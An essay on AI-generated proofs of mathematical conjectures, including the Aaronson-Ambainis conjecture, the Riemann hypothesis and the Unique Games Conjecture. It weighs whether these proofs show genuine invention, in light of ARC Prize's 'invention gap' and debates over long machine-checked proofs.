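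Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that the model was prompted to share the work among as many as 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. If all 64 worked for eight hours, that would be 512 agent-hours, although agent-hours are only a rough measure of computation.

The proof is short, and Howlett writes that it needed surprisingly few new ideas. It combined methods that people had already tried and got a little more out of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suspects that experts avoid problems with a reputation for difficulty, so some "hard" problems may have easy solutions that nobody has spent enough time looking for.

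OpenAI was puzzled that a model capable of this proof scored so low on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Poor memory settings explained part of the gap. The tasks also differ in that the conjecture came with a precise goal, whereas the model had to work out the goal of the games.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Quantum computers can factor large numbers far faster than any known method for ordinary computers, by exploiting a hidden repeating pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether quantum computers could also be exponentially faster at answering yes-or-no questions about random data, which almost never has a pattern. They measured speed by how few times a computer has to read its input.

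The two researchers showed that the answer is no if a certain statement about polynomials is true. Take a polynomial whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. If the value varies much, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it, however many inputs there are. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

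The influence of an input is the change in f when that input flips, squared and averaged over all 16 settings. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02.

An ordinary computer can use this fact to imitate a quantum one:

1. If the quantum computer reads its input T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T.
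2. The ordinary computer reads the most influential bit, which fixes part of the polynomial.
3. It repeats this with the polynomial that remains.
4. It stops when the value hardly varies any more, and by then it knows the chance of a yes for most inputs.

The number of readings grows as a fixed power of T, so the quantum computer can't have an exponential advantage.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced its proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November. Its research system, which ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, had found the proof some weeks earlier. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. Without the number of copies, the three days of running time give little indication of how much computation the system used. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*,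 Aaronson (2026) writes that he also doesn't know how much PSI's harness contributed compared with the model.

*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides this proof into four main steps and relates each to existing research. The four researchers told PSI that the proof "draws on and extends" several lines of work and brings them together "in a rather magical way". They had proved a special case themselves in August, so people were already close. Aaronson thinks that people would very likely have found a full proof given some more years. The proof therefore seems to combine existing ideas skilfully and extend some of them.

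### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this hypothesis implies the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are about 2.2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate is off by at most about 18 billion, or one part in 120 million.

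Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts Alpöge's approach with OpenAI's. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, while OpenAI got most of the several hundred results it released in October from a single prompt each. The length of the work isn't enough to estimate how much computation the proof used, because the number of agents is unknown.

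The argument uses mostly familiar methods. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio finds that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. One of its tools is the theta lift, a standard operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online atlas of the argument, it chains together about √x of these lifts, where x is the size of the primes under study, or about a million lifts for primes around a trillion.

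Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a toy problem. Claude proposed the length of the chain, and Alpöge expected that length alone to astonish other specialists. The tool was old, but apparently nobody had thought of using it on that scale, so it is hard to say whether Claude's proposal counts as a new idea.

*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* by Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, likens Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force chess and reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. Yates (2026), who is a mathematician, suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that it may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, a reference to the move with which the program AlphaGo surprised professional players in a 2016 Go match. The two comparisons are less opposed than they look, because AlphaGo also found its move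 by search, guided by learning, and a search can find something new to everyone.

Any verdict on this proof is provisional, because nobody fully understands it yet. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### A stranger construction

The best evidence for a new idea comes from another problem, the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is intractable to find approximate answers even slightly better than those current methods give. OpenAI's proof was part of the October release. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read it that night and sent her impressions to her husband, Aaronson, who published them.

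According to Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way of writing information that lets a checker detect errors by reading only a few symbols. She did not recognise it as either of the usual choices, the long code or the short code, and called it a "crazy recursive construction". She found the paper almost unreadable and suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

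Her comments were only a first reaction, but they count against the claim that AI can only rearrange known parts, because she is an expert on the problem and didn't recognise this part. Her comments don't show that the code will be useful for anything else.

### The invention gap

In December, Faisal reports, ARC Prize said that leading AI systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them precisely enough for a solution to be checked. It gave two examples, the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In its view, both drew on the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 measures: acquiring a goal, planning, memory and exploration. It sees a remaining "invention gap" on tasks that require genuinely new ideas. ARC Prize is designing ARC-AGI-4 to measure that gap and plans to launch it in the first quarter of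 2027. Case and Danger describe the new benchmark's subject as open-ended innovation.

"Exhaustively" is a poor description of what the systems did. If each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof had offered only two plausible choices, the number of possible proofs would have about five million digits. No computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them, so Claude and Alpöge must have been very good at picking promising steps.

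The words "once formalized" are better supported. People posed every problem described above. In the quantum case, Aaronson and Ambainis arguably took the most inventive step in 2009, when they turned a question about computers into a statement about polynomials. PSI's system then proved the statement. It would be much stronger evidence of invention if an AI posed a question that mathematicians then organised their careers around, as some did around this conjecture.

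So whether the gap exists depends on what counts as inventing something:

| Kind of novelty | Example | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| New combination of known methods | The cycle double cover proof | Anyone who knows the earlier attempts |
| New object built for one proof | The code in the Unique Games proof | A few specialists |
| Concept that others reuse elsewhere | Too early to tell for the proofs of 2026 | The field, after some years |
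| New question or framework | The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, by people | The field, after some years |

AI systems have clearly achieved the first kind and probably the second. ARC Prize's claim is least likely to be wrong about the last two, but this is partly because nobody could yet have confirmed an example of either.

The judges also have to apply the same standard to people. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch jokes that AI, unlike most mathematicians, is "merely combining known ideas" and writing them up badly. Human proofs also build on earlier ones. After experts have explained a proof in terms of the literature, almost any step looks like an extension of earlier work.

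Gasarch's post also points to a more objective test. Mathematicians sometimes prove that a whole class of techniques can't solve a problem. For instance, some techniques would work equally well if every computer had access to an outside source of answers. Such techniques can't settle whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. If a theorem of this kind ruled out every known technique for some problem and an AI then solved it, the AI's method would have to be new. However, few such theorems rule out every known technique.

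A result can also be startling without passing this test. In November OpenAI proved that the fastest way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most shocked by the proof that nothing faster is possible, because he had never expected proving that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. His surprise shows that experts had misjudged the problem, but not whether the proof contains a new concept or whether an easier route had always existed, as with the cycle double cover.

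Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to pay its $1 million prize for an AI proof of the hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute wrote the rules "in a pre-AI era". OpenAI's agents reached the Navier-Stokes result in 88 hours, but Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, asks what counts as an AI discovery when so much human research came first.

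### Whether the standard keeps moving

Supporters of AI can complain that critics redefine what is missing after each success. The Riemann hypothesis is their best example. Zador recounts that in March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. In October Tao still thought it needed something beyond current AI, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later, and people soon remarked that it contained no new kind of mathematics.

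That remark might be an excuse, but it might also reflect a discovery about the problem. Before the proof, nobody knew which tools would be enough. If old tools were enough, the forecast about the hypothesis was wrong, and the proof is weaker evidence of invention than everyone had expected. Tao's second condition may also have been met, since the argument joins many parts of number theory. Zador has measured how widely the proof's steps are spread across fields and how often they link two fields, but his automated counts can't show whether a link is new.

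ARC Prize responds to the complaint by saying that each of its tests is meant to measure the gap that remains, so a test that AI has mastered has served its purpose. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the move from puzzles to games as a step from passive reasoning to adapting on the fly. Chollet has also named an end point, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

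This is a reasonable way to run a series of tests, and a new test is no evidence that the old one was worthless. But it also means that passing any single test cannot show that the gap has closed. Invention also fits Chollet's standard awkwardly, because most people never come up with a new mathematical concept. ARC-AGI-4 will have to either use small inventions that ordinary people make easily or compare AI with a much more exceptional group than the earlier tests did. Publishing the criteria before any system attempts the test would address most of the complaint about moving standards.

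### What a shorter proof is good for

Like a short program that captures a puzzle's rule, an elegant proof can be worth more than a long proof of the same result, because people can check it, teach it, and borrow its method for other problems. In 2019 Hao Huang settled the Sensitivity Conjecture, a long-standing question about functions of 0s and 1s, with a very short argument. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson estimated that the argument was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder to find than to fully grasp. By contrast, Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann proof in months, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil its ideas.

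In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. By that definition, 17 million lines that nobody has read are not a proof.

The opposing view is that a correct proof settles the question however ugly it is, and that people can tidy it up afterwards. Lean has strengthened this view by doing much of the checking. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and the Lean community did so for the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Other mathematicians can now rely on the theorem even though they can't yet learn from its proof.

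Human proofs have often started out ugly as well. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls that as a student in 1985 he checked every step of an early manuscript by Johan Håstad, but had no intuition to offer when his adviser asked for it. He really understood the result years later, after helping to write a different proof. Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for this later work, which gives a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him.

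Simplification can greatly affect whether anyone uses a result. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. It had a gap, and mathematicians mostly ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages in 1824.

AI is already speeding up this stage. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau-Siegel zeros don't exist. Such zeros would violate the generalized Riemann hypothesis and badly disrupt the expected pattern of the primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians produced ever simpler versions of the proof within weeks. Ben Green of Oxford talked to OpenAI's Astra to work out a version that Tao called "particularly elegant", and Green said that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, then used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to get the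 proof down to three pages. He wanted to rely on more elementary tools, and the shorter length was a side effect.
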